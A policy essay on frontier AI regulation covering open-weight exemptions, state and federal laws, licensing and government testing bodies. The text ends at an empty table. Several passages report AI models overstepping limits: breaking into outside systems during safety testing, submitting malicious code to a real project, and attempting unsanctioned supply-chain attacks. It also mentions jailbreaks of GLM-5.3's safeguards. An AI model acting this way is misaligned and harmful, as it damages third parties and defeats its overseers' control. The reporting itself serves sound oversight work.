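
### How the laws treat open models

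An explicit but narrow exemption in the EU's AI Act frees developers of some open-weight models from writing the technical documentation that other developers must give to the European AI Office and to companies that build on their models. To qualify, a developer must release a general-purpose model under a free and open-source license that lets anyone use, modify and redistribute it, and must publish the weights and information about the model's design and use. Exempt developers must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data.

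The exemption ends when a model counts as posing "systemic risk", which triggers the Act's heavier duties. It therefore helps small open models but not those that compete with the leading companies' models.

Lawmakers also have to decide who is responsible for a modified version of a model. In the EU, a company that fine-tunes someone else's model has only light transparency duties, according to CSIS. Under European Commission guidelines from 2025, the company generally becomes the provider of a new model if its changes took more than a third of the computing used to train the original.

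California's vetoed bill, SB 1047, would have left far more responsibility with the original developer, requiring it to take reasonable care that neither its models nor derivatives of them caused mass harm. A company that fine-tuned a covered model would have become responsible for the result only if it spent at least $10 million on the work. If a criminal had spent $50,000 to strip the safeguards from an open model, a court would have asked whether the original developer had been careful enough. The $10 million threshold would have protected start-ups and universities that adapt models, but it would have left open developers with legal risk from adaptations they could not control. Closed developers face less of this risk because customers normally fine-tune their models on the developer's own systems.

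SB 1047 also required developers to be able to shut down their models and derivatives, which CSIS calls one of the bill's most controversial provisions. Late amendments limited the requirement to copies under the developer's control, so a developer of open-weight models could have complied. The newer bills in California, New York, Illinois and Michigan contain no shutdown requirement.

California's current law, SB 53, has no open-weight exemption, but little in it makes one necessary, because its main duties arise before or at release, when a developer still controls the model. Developers must explain in their required framework how they secure their "unreleased" weights, so publishing weights is not in itself a security failure.

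The U.S. House text of the federal FRONTIER Act takes a similar approach. It defines "deploy" to include making a model available for copying and modification, so open developers publish the same reports as closed ones. The bill gives the release of weights as an example of a substantial modification, so a company that sells access to a model and later publishes its weights must issue a second report if the change calls for a new risk assessment. The bill's framework has to protect only "nonpublic" weights.

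Two of the bill's other provisions are weaker for open models. Developers must report the critical safety incidents they learn of, but an open developer has no logs of what users do and will seldom learn of any. An emergency order from the Secretary of Commerce covers fine-tuned or merged versions of the suspended model and later models trained largely on its outputs, but it binds only the developer, its affiliates and successors, and anyone who knowingly acts together with them. An unconnected company that downloaded the weights before the order could presumably keep running them.

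The bill's definition of a frontier model could cover companies that build on open models, because it counts the original training together with any later fine-tuning. If a start-up spent a few thousand dollars adapting a downloaded frontier model, the total computing would still be above 10^26 operations. On one reading, the start-up would become a frontier developer and would have to publish reports and disclose incidents. California avoids this by counting only the computing the developer itself used, and Congress could copy that wording.

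### How far open models trail closed ones

The case for treating open models leniently depends partly on how far they lag behind the frontier, because companies and governments can use that time to prepare.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured the gap on a general index of ability. For each major open release, he counted the days back to the first publicly available closed model with an equal score:

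| Open-weight model | Developer | Days behind at release |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | Moonshot AI | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot AI | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | 175 |

The table shows no steady trend. The gap was almost the same for Llama, released in July 2024, as for Kimi K3.1 Pro, released in November 2026. Raschka cautions that laboratories may have reached these scores earlier with private models, which would make the real gap larger.

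Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in hacking roughly agree. The UK AI Security Institute's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that recent open models matched closed ones released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. In July, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated Z.ai's previous model. Its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) put the model about six months behind American ones in general ability and four months behind in hacking.

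The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the Select Committee on China, said that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in cybersecurity. It cited a finding that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits about as well as an American model from five months before. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, gives a longer lag for GLM-5.3, but counts back from October, about two months after Z.ai announced the model. Mantell and Stewart (2026) also warn in *The Epoch Brief* that some of the underlying scores rest on only a few tests. Measured by release dates, these sources all put the lag at roughly four to seven months. The committee was right that the lag is short, but five months is not much shorter than six.

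### One ability, released two ways

That American model, Claude Mythos Preview, is a good test of an open-weight exemption. In April 2026 Anthropic judged it too dangerous for general release and gave access only to trusted defenders, who used it to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks of safety work, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported, and then published them for anyone to use. GLM-5.3 scores 160 and Mythos Preview 165 on the cybersecurity index that Mantell and Stewart describe.

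Suppose two American companies, both large enough to face the heavier duties, each trained a model with this ability using more than 10^26 operations. One keeps its model closed and the other publishes the weights.

| Rule | Closed model | Open-weight model |
|---|---|---|
| A full exemption for open weights | All duties | None |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the model, reduce its risks, secure it, report serious incidents | The same |
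| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, report on the model, report incidents | The same, but the security duty ends for published weights |
| FRONTIER Act | Framework, reports and a yearly audit; an emergency order can end all use | The same paperwork; an emergency order can stop the developer's distribution but not the use of existing copies |

A full exemption would free an open-weight model from oversight even though nobody can stop its misuse. It would also reward a large company for publishing weights when a careful assessment might have led it not to.

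Open models also have weaker safeguards. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) report in *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time but failed against protected Claude models. They work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM-5.3's developer, Z.ai, so the comparison calls for some caution. Still, American government testers also rated GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model yet. According to the House committee, anyone can remove its safeguards with a few thousand dollars of computing.

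It is less clear how much harm this has done. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) revisits his argument from a few weeks earlier that little had changed in the month after the release, and that even an accidental release of Mythos's weights would have sped up cyberattacks without transforming them. By late October, after a wave of critical vulnerability disclosures, he largely stood by this but was "nervous about it". The House committee cites breaches at several large South Korean financial institutions in September and October, in which the attacker reportedly used a Chinese hacking tool running on a DeepSeek model. Those breaches are a real harm from an open model, though not from GLM-5.3, and a determined attacker might have managed them with other tools.

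The benefits of open weights are easier to observe. Researchers at Epoch AI used GLM-5.3 to build a website that could steal files from anyone who visited it in Firefox. Work like this helps software makers fix flaws, but OpenAI and Anthropic require organizations to register before using the models best suited to it. A university or small security firm needs no permission to use a model with public weights, and it can repeat a test years later on exactly the same model. A hospital or bank can also use one to examine its logs and code without sending them to an outside company.

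A sensible rule would exempt open developers from duties they cannot perform after release and keep all the duties they can perform before it. Testing should also cover the model with its safeguards removed, since that is what an attacker will have. This burdens an open developer no more than a closed one, apart from the extra round of testing. The hard case is a model that fails, because the developer's only safe choice is then to withhold the weights or delay their release.

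Lawmakers could require a minimum wait before an open-weight model is released, such as 90 days after the first closed model of equal ability became public. By Raschka's count, this rule would have delayed Kimi K3.1 Pro by 26 days and Llama 3.1 by 19, and would not have delayed DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K3 or Ergo. But a general index of ability is a crude measure of danger, and a closed company could delay an open rival by keeping its own model private. To prevent that, the wait would need an end date that depended only on when the open developer had filed its test results.

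### Open does not mean small

Many of the leading open models come from developers other than the volunteers, universities and start-ups that defenders of an open-weight exemption often have in mind. Amazon released Ergo on December 1, 2026. Mistral also releases open-weight models, and Alibaba makes Qwen. The House committee found that leading Chinese developers are sustaining heavy losses with the help of state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidized computing.

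Size thresholds already exempt small developers of open-weight models from the heavier duties. A separate exemption for open-weight models would therefore lift those duties only from companies above the thresholds, such as Amazon. This is the best argument against such an exemption, and it also explains why a large company might lobby for one.

The House chairs who wrote the November report, Republicans John Moolenaar and Andrew Garbarino, were more worried about dependence on China. The House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026) describes a choice between expensive or proprietary American models and cheap, capable Chinese ones. DoorDash told investigators it might need six months to replace one Chinese model embedded in a larger system. The report also says new licenses for some Chinese models require certain large commercial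 users to negotiate separate agreements. A model with such a license would probably not qualify for the EU's exemption, which requires that anyone be free to use the model.

The report's evidence is limited because the investigation obtained documents from only three companies and the committees consulted frontier AI developers, who compete with open models. One of these developers made the claim that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview. But the recommendations do not simply favor these developers. Smalley (2026) writes in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that the report proposes a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure functions, as well as an American open-weight initiative, which would give closed developers a new competitor at home.

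The ban without the initiative would shelter closed incumbents from much of their cheapest competition. Strict American limits on releasing weights would do the same, and they would probably restrict Amazon long before they restricted Z.ai. The FRONTIER Act covers developers operating in "interstate or foreign commerce", which in principle includes a Chinese company whose models Americans download. But a US court would struggle to collect a fine of $1 million a day in Beijing, and a fine would not remove the copies already running on American servers. If the rules made Ergo's successor too risky to release, Airbnb could still use Qwen.

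## Publishing safety plans instead of needing a license

Size thresholds and open-weight exemptions determine which developers carry the heavier duties. For those developers, much depends on whether they need an official's permission to release a model or only have to publish what they did to make it safe. In 2023 the debate was mostly about requiring permission. The state laws that followed rely on publication, but since June 2026 the federal government has run a review that many people say is effectively a license.

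### The licenses proposed in 2023

Sam Altman proposed to the Senate an agency that would license any AI work above a certain scale of capability and could revoke the licenses of companies that broke safety standards. He added that the rules should not hold back smaller companies, open-source projects or researchers.

*Frontier AI Regulation*, by Anderljung and his co-authors, was more detailed and more tentative. It proposed that officials set safety standards, make developers register and report, and have some means of enforcing compliance. The standards would cover risk assessment before release, scrutiny by outside experts, release decisions based on the assessments, and monitoring afterwards. For enforcement, the paper considered a supervisor with power to punish companies after a breach and, as a stronger option, a license that companies would need before going ahead.

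The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor objected that licensing was neither feasible nor effective. Training costs keep falling, so an agency trying to keep a given ability out of the wrong hands would have to police more and more people. Licensing would also leave fewer models in use, with more products built on each, so a flaw in one model could affect every product built on it. Their point about cost is stronger against licenses meant to contain an ability forever than against licenses meant to delay its spread by a few months. Open-weight models now trail closed ones by roughly four to seven months.

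Neel Guha and colleagues, most of them at Stanford, found a different weakness in licensing. A licensing agency needs a test of whether a model is safe, and in 2023 there was no agreed test. Without one, an agency short of technical staff would rely on the companies it was supposed to license. They were almost as critical of disclosure rules, because lawmakers can easily require disclosure but officials struggle to verify what companies disclose.

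Congress could help a licensing agency keep its rules up to date by exempting it from slow procedures, such as taking public comments on every new standard. But newcomers would then lose a chance to object to standards built around OpenAI's practices.

The competition argument returned in 2026, when the American Enterprise Institute's *White House AI Vetting Proposal Is Bad Policy* favored standards that practitioners develop from experience, as less likely than licensing to "calcify into a competitive moat". Licensing may create such a moat, but the practitioners with the most experience work for the incumbents, so their standards could protect those companies too.

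### How a license delays a newcomer

Suppose Labs A and B from the size-threshold examples each finish a new model on the same day, and both need a license. Lab A has $20 billion a year in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending. Lab B has $80 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending.

1. Both write an application. Lab A adapts the one it filed last year, while Lab B starts from nothing.
2. The agency reviews them. Its staff already know Lab A's training methods and safeguards, so even fair-minded reviewers will have more questions for Lab B, and each round of questions takes time.
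3. Lab A goes on selling the models that the agency has already licensed. Lab B has little else to sell.
4. Lab B asks investors to cover the gap, without being able to tell them when the license will come or whether it will.
5. If the agency refuses, Lab A has lost a product. Lab B may have lost the company.

The table shows what each lab would spend and earn during the wait if nothing else changed. People argued over these three periods in 2026, when officials were drafting the federal review.

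| Length of wait | Lab B spends | Lab B earns | Lab A spends | Lab A earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | $38 million | $3 million | $384 million | $767 million |
| 30 days | $82 million | $7 million | $822 million | $1.6 billion |
| 90 days | $247 million | $20 million | $2.5 billion | $4.9 billion |

One 30-day wait leaves Lab B about $75 million short, many times what it would plausibly spend on compliance paperwork in a year. Lab A's existing sales are twice its costs.

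These figures overstate the harm somewhat. Lab B's engineers can work on the next model during the review, so the money also pays for that work. And if every developer waits equally long, the order in which they reach the market stays the same. The harm to a newcomer comes from having little income during a wait with no fixed end. A review with a deadline, after which the developer may release the model unless the agency has objected in writing, would remove a large part of the disadvantage. But it would also allow the release of a dangerous model if the agency was too slow to object.

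### The duties that replaced the license

California first tried a stricter approach than publication with SB 1047, which was vetoed. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes that bill as including safety duties that applied before training began, yearly outside audits and penalties tied to the cost of a model's computing. State bills after the veto shifted toward transparency and away from liability, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025).

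SB 53, the law California passed instead, works roughly as follows for a company above its revenue threshold.

The company writes and publishes a frontier AI framework. The clause-by-clause chart in Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act* lists ten subjects that the framework has to cover. They include the thresholds at which the company would consider a model's abilities potentially catastrophic, the safeguards it would then apply, its use of outside assessors, its response to incidents, and the risks from models that it uses only internally. The law specifies the subjects but lets the company decide how dangerous is too dangerous and which tests to run.

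The company must then follow the framework and review it at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. It may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity or national security, but it must describe the redactions as far as it can and keep the full text for five years.

When the company releases a model, it publishes a report, which can be part of the "system card" that most leading developers already issue. The report covers basic facts such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. A company of this size also summarizes its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and the role of outside evaluators. Nobody has to approve the report, so the company can publish it the same day as the release.

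A company has to report a critical safety incident to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or to a suitable authority if people are in imminent danger. Such an incident can be unauthorized access to model weights that leads to injury or death, harm from a catastrophic risk that has come true, a loss of control that causes injury or loss of property, or a model deceiving its developer to evade monitoring in a way that shows materially greater risk.

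These categories leave out events that most people would want reported. In August 2026 Meta became the third big lab, after Anthropic and OpenAI, to disclose that a model had broken into another company's systems during safety testing (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*). A contractor had mistakenly given the model internet access, and the model exploited a flaw in an outside service and made unauthorized changes. The incident probably fell outside all four of California's categories, unless it counted as loss of property or the model had deceived its developer. New York's original bill would have been more likely to cover it, because its list of incidents included a model acting on its own without a user's request.

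SB 53 also protects employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical incidents. The company may not punish them for telling the authorities about a specific and substantial danger, and a large developer must run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. An engineer on the product side who notices the same danger does not get this protection.

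The company may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or its compliance with its framework, though the law excuses a statement made in good faith that was reasonable in the circumstances. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million in penalties for each violation, which is about 26 minutes of sales for a company with $20 billion in annual revenue.

New York took a similar path in a single bill. The version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) that its legislature passed in June 2025 prohibited the release of any model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. This was close to a license requirement, but without a licensing agency. A developer would have had to decide for itself whether its model met the standard, then defend that decision in court. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on the understanding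 that legislators would rewrite it to resemble California's law. The amended law takes effect in January 2027 and places an oversight office inside the state's financial regulator.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | SB 53 | New York's bill of June 2025 | New York's law as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline for reporting an incident | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
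| Highest penalty | 10% of the model's computing cost, then 30% | $1 million per violation | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Ban on releasing an unreasonably risky model | Yes | No | Yes | No |

For a model that took $1 billion of computing to train, SB 1047's penalties could have reached $100 million for a first violation and $300 million for a later one. Penalties that large would have been a serious threat to an incumbent and could have put a newcomer out of business, whereas a flat $1 million penalty threatens neither.

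Illinois enacted a third law of this kind in mid-2026 and added an audit requirement. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* (2026) suggests that the three laws could amount to a national standard in practice, and CSIS sees an emerging consensus around implementing and publishing safety frameworks. If so, a new company would have one kind of document to write and could study the leading companies' versions first.

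### Europe's code and its easier terms

The European Union asks companies for more information, and a larger share of it goes to officials instead of the public. The AI Act sets out the duties. A voluntary Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes one way to meet them. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed it, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

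Under that chapter, the developer of a model above the Act's threshold for systemic risk writes a framework, much as in California, and sends it to the European AI Office, along with a report on each model by the time the model is released. The public sees only summaries of these documents, and only where publishing them helps to assess or reduce the risks. The deadline for reporting an incident depends on the harm: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for serious damage to health, property or the environment.

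The Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company with $20 billion in sales could be fined up to $600 million, which is 600 times California's penalty for one violation.

The code also carries out the Act's call for simpler compliance by small and medium-sized companies. They may comply in proportion to their means and ask the AI Office for help, for instance in finding outside evaluators. This help eases the problem of fixed costs while still requiring the firm to do the work. But the terms are loose, and how much relief a start-up gets depends on the office's staffing and willingness to help. The EU's usual definition of a small or medium-sized company, which is based on headcount and sales or assets, might also include a well-funded lab with a small staff and no sales.

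### Promises a company writes for itself

Publishing safety plans does well on most of the tests for whether oversight entrenches the leading companies. It costs little, nobody can delay a release, and a newcomer writes its own standard. But no outsider judges whether that standard is good enough.

This approach can penalize a company for making a more specific promise. Suppose one company commits to withhold any model that gives a novice meaningful help with a biological weapon until two outside teams have failed to break its safeguards, and another commits to apply "safeguards appropriate to the risk". If both release the same model with the same weak safeguards, the first has broken its framework and may owe $1 million, while the second has probably kept its promise. Companies will therefore tend to drop any number or deadline that someone could later hold against them.

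A similar case arose within weeks of the law taking effect. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had violated SB 53 by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity risk as high. The group argued that OpenAI's own framework therefore required safeguards against the model acting contrary to its developer's intentions, and that OpenAI had not put them in place. OpenAI replied that it had complied with the law. It said the framework's wording was ambiguous and that it had intended the safeguards for models that combined hacking skill with the ability to work alone for long periods.

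The dispute was mostly about the meaning of a sentence that OpenAI wrote and can rewrite, and had little to do with whether the release was safe. Only the attorney general can sue under SB 53, so a watchdog can do little more than publicize what it finds. Still, there was a legal question to raise only because OpenAI had to publish a framework and follow it.

Anthropic took a different approach to the risk of being held to its words. In December 2025 it published a compliance framework for the California law and kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document. Two months later it revised the voluntary policy, dropping a pledge not to train more capable models unless it could be sure in advance that its safety measures were adequate. Companies may have good reasons to keep two documents, since a voluntary policy can be more ambitious than a legal one. But this may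 leave their boldest promises in a document that no attorney general can easily enforce.

The law would build on company frameworks that outside reviewers had already graded. In December 2025 researchers at the nonprofit SaferAI scored twelve companies' frameworks against 65 criteria from risk management in other dangerous industries. The best scored 35 percent and the worst 8 percent. Hardly any company stated in numbers how much risk it would tolerate or the level of ability at which it would stop development. The same month, the Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that grades companies on safety more broadly, gave none of them better than a C+.

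SaferAI also calculated that a company adopting the best practice from each of the twelve frameworks would still have scored only 52 percent. This low score matters because SB 53 has developers explain how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices", and only a handful of companies work at the frontier, so their habits become the benchmark. This is a mild form of entrenchment through rules that copy incumbents' practice. It does not shut newcomers out, because they can depart from the benchmark and explain why. The more likely harm is that following a weak consensus comes to be seen as compliance.

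Defenders reply that disclosure is a first step. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* describes it as building the information that future AI policy will need, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can follow. This is persuasive up to a point. If the companies had kept their frameworks private, nobody could have scored twelve of them, and legislators could not have learned from the scores that numerical tolerances were missing.

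But the evidence has gaps where regulators would most need it to write later rules. Each company picks its own thresholds and tests, so the results are hard to compare. Incident reports go to a state office, which will publish anonymized annual summaries starting in 2027. The break-ins of summer 2026 became known because companies chose to disclose them.

Lawmakers could close part of this gap by requiring every framework to name, for each danger, a measurable result that would stop a release. Companies could choose the results, but a vague framework would itself be a violation. The rule would add little cost for newcomers and prevent incumbents from making only vague promises.

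### The federal review of 2026

While the states were settling on published safety plans, the White House created something closer to the 2023 proposals. President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, 2026, after Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April.

The White House's order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gave security agencies 60 days to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking abilities of AI models and to set the threshold for a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models meet it. The agencies had the same 60 days to design a voluntary framework through which a developer can ask whether a model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to choose "trusted partners" that get the model early. The order states that it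 is not intended to authorize "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

A May draft of the order allowed up to 90 days of access, while some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The final order provides 30 days, which come before a developer releases the model to trusted partners. It sets no limit on the time between that release and the public one.

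OpenAI had to wait during that second interval. On June 12 the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the public lost access to Fable for a time. Two weeks later OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 and said it would begin with a small group of partners at the government's request. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out this sequence and concludes that the export controls made a voluntary program compulsory, because every other developer had seen what might follow a refusal.

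Adam Conner, who wrote the article, used the same label in October in *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), a piece in the legal publication Lawfare that listed what the public still did not know. He is a critic of the administration, but people with other politics reached the same view. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) called the program de facto preapproval in June, and Adam Thierer of the free-market R Street Institute told Nolan much the same in August. OpenAI went along but said that such a process should not become the "long-term default", according to RANE's *From Laissez Faire to Licensing* (2026).

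The licensing label fits the events of June and July better than it fits the order. A licensing agency has the legal power to refuse a license, but this program has no legal power of its own. According to the online journal Just Security, the order invokes no statute that would allow mandatory licensing, and courts would probably stop any attempt to impose it. The pressure came from export controls, which are a separate power. A developer could therefore lawfully decline the review and still have its model blocked, and it would have to challenge the block in a different case. Even a lawsuit that it would win in two years would do little to help a newcomer living on its investors' money.

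### What outsiders know about the framework

The administration finished the framework by its August 1 deadline but did not publish it. On August 4, officials went through it with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and others. *The White House says its AI framework is done* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had already reviewed a draft.

Most of what outsiders know comes from unnamed people who attended such meetings. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reported their description of a covered model as one that is closed-source, has state-of-the-art abilities and poses national security risks. Nolan's source said that the framework did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers hand over a model when it is nearly ready for launch, and a mix of officials reviews it in a secure setting where the company's staff have limited access. If the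 accounts are right, this limit on staff access goes further than the state laws, which let a company use an unreleased model internally as long as it reports on the risks.

The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text under the Freedom of Information Act on August 7 and sued on September 1. Through the lawsuit, it also seeks to learn which companies take part and what legal authority the program rests on (Allen, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release*). In October the government refused to release anything, despite an agreement the two sides had reached in September (The Information, *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*).

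Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) describes the government's index of the withheld records. One is the framework itself, which is seven pages long. Another is a seven-page draft of an executive order from May, which the government pointed to for the legal authority. The other 28 are messages to AI labs naming the trusted partners that officials had cleared for early access to a model. The earliest message dates from June 25, more than five weeks before the framework was finished, so officials were approving customers before they had written down the rules for doing so.

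The government argued that disclosing the framework could gravely damage national security, and it relied partly on the exemption for classified information. Constantin had reported in August that the framework was not classified, although its benchmarks and thresholds were. Either officials classified it later or the report was wrong.

Some of this secrecy may be justified. A published benchmark for hacking ability could help a hostile developer measure its progress, and a company that knew the exact threshold could train a model to score just below it. But these reasons apply only to the test and its pass mark. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute told The Daily Signal, for its *SCOOP* (2026), that there may be good reasons to classify the benchmark but none "to hide how the program works".

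### What an unpublished framework costs a newcomer

A developer outside the meetings cannot tell whether its next model will count as covered, which documents to prepare, how long the trusted-partner stage may last, or whom to appeal to. The order lets any developer seek a determination, but an outside developer would be asking about a procedure that OpenAI had already read and commented on. *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework* (Gold, 2026) reports that the administration had generally left smaller and open-source companies out of its conversations. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) makes this its central criticism.

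Twenty-eight organizations, from Public Citizen to Americans for Prosperity, asked the president in September to publish the White House AI framework. Their letter, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026), warned that sharing it only with the largest companies could "enable regulatory capture" and entrench their models. The organizations accepted that officials might need to withhold some parts.

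The choice of trusted partners may matter more than the delay. According to the government's index, officials choose the partners from confidential customer lists received for national security purposes. The labs probably supply those lists. In that case, the customers who get a new model weeks early are already an incumbent's customers. A newcomer with few customers has few names to put forward, and a bank or utility that wants early access to strong models has a reason to sign with OpenAI. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) notes that there are no public criteria for becoming a trusted partner, and that the NSA's director both sets the threshold and decides which models meet it. It recommends that the government's standards institute publish criteria based on what an organization does.

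Harm to newcomers is still a prediction. The publicly known delays affected Anthropic and OpenAI, and nobody has pointed to a smaller company that lost a launch or a customer because of the review. Protect Democracy's *Office of the National Cyber Director Complaint* (2026) alleges that new models are already going through the process, but outsiders cannot see which companies made them. This secrecy makes it equally hard for critics to prove their claim and for the government to refute it.

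It is unclear whether leaving out open-weight models would help or hurt companies trying to catch up. Some of the people Nolan interviewed thought it would help, because those companies would face fewer hurdles. Others feared that customers would come to prefer closed models with the government's apparent approval. The exclusion also leaves out the Chinese models that worry Washington most.

California's rule for redactions offers a workable compromise. Officials could publish the seven pages, black out the threshold and any description of the tests, and say what kind of material they had removed. They could also add a deadline for the trusted-partner stage. A start-up would then know the steps and the longest possible wait, which is most of what it needs to plan and fund a launch. For now, even the program's coverage could change without notice. The Daily Signal reported in August that the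 administration was considering extending the review to open models. A developer about to publish its weights would have no public text to show whether that had happened.

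## Evaluation bodies run by governments

California and New York let each developer choose the tests for its own models and publish the results. If a public body ran the tests instead, OpenAI and Google would no longer evaluate their own models, and a small developer would not have to pay for its own test laboratory.

The saving could be large. Suppose a laboratory for measuring models' hacking ability costs $3 million to build and a few thousand dollars to use for each model. If every company has to build its own, the expense is a far larger share of revenue for Lab B from the earlier examples ($80 million a year) than for Lab A ($20 billion). If a government builds one laboratory and tests everyone, neither company pays much. Customers can also compare the results, because every model is tested the same way.

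However, Lab B benefits only if the government tests it, and evaluators with few staff will probably start with the strongest models, which belong to the incumbents. A bank choosing between two suppliers might then prefer the one with an official evaluation, so public testing would give the incumbents a free credential. To avoid this, a public tester could reserve some of its time for any developer that asks.

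### One evaluation from access to consequence

The UK's AI Security Institute, a research organization inside the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in 2026. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), the tests took place before the model's public release and with the filters that block hacking requests turned off. OpenAI controlled this access, which ordinary customers don't have, so the institute depends on the company most at this stage. It also has to trust that OpenAI will release the same version the institute tested.

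The institute had more control over the testing. It used other AI models to simulate everything around GPT-6 Astra, so no action reached a real system. It had good reason for this precaution because Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had submitted malicious code to a real software project during one of the institute's tests in July, according to the institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026).

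The institute's findings, published on September 28, were unfavorable to OpenAI. In the simulations, GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorized attacks at a higher rate than OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5.

The institute has no power to delay a release, and no one was required to act on its findings, so they matter only if OpenAI, its customers or another authority does so.

### The December tests

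On December 1 the institute published a second set of results, which are the best recent evidence of what a public evaluator can do. They cover Zero Energy, a cyber range (a simulated computer network for practicing attacks and defense). In April Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete an easier range, which imitated a small, weakly defended company. The institute then built harder ranges in consultation with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, according to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

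Zero Energy imitates a better-protected company. Its designers put the security plan through a review and left no deliberate way in, as the abstract of the AI Security Institute's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes. The institute ran three OpenAI models against it without human help:

- GPT-6.2 Astra compromised the network in all 12 runs.
- GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11 runs, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026).
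- GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time.

GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50 in computing, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). The institute put the median cost at $168.

GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all twelve runs. The sample is small, but a model with a 78 percent success rate would win twelve independent runs only about 5 percent of the time, so Astra's true rate on this network is probably higher than 78 percent.

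The conditions favored the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, no security team was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. Companies therefore can't use the results to estimate how likely a criminal with the public version would be to break in. The results still show that a government laboratory can build a test hard enough to distinguish one generation of models from the next, and that it will publish its own mistakes.

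The test also has a short useful life. A range that the best model beats every time cannot measure a stronger model, and only about eight months passed between the first success on the easy range and the report on the hard one. A single grant for a laboratory will therefore not be enough, because an evaluator must keep building new tests.

All three models came from OpenAI. The institute expects to test other companies' models in future, but until it does, nobody can use Zero Energy to compare OpenAI with Anthropic or Google. The results also supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models as "Critical" for cybersecurity. This confirmation is useful, but finding a danger that a company has denied would be a harder test of the institute's independence.

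The most visible response was advice to possible victims. The National Cyber Security Centre told organizations to reassess their resilience, according to *GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026). The public could already use GPT-6.2 Astra by then.

### Four public bodies compared

The UK institute has more money and a longer public record than the US center, and the European Union's AI Office has much stronger legal powers than either. The US center began as the AI Safety Institute, became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (Associated Press, via ABC News, 2026) puts the center's funding at $10 million a year, about one-eighth of the UK institute's budget.

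| Body | Legal basis | Money | Access to models | Power over release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
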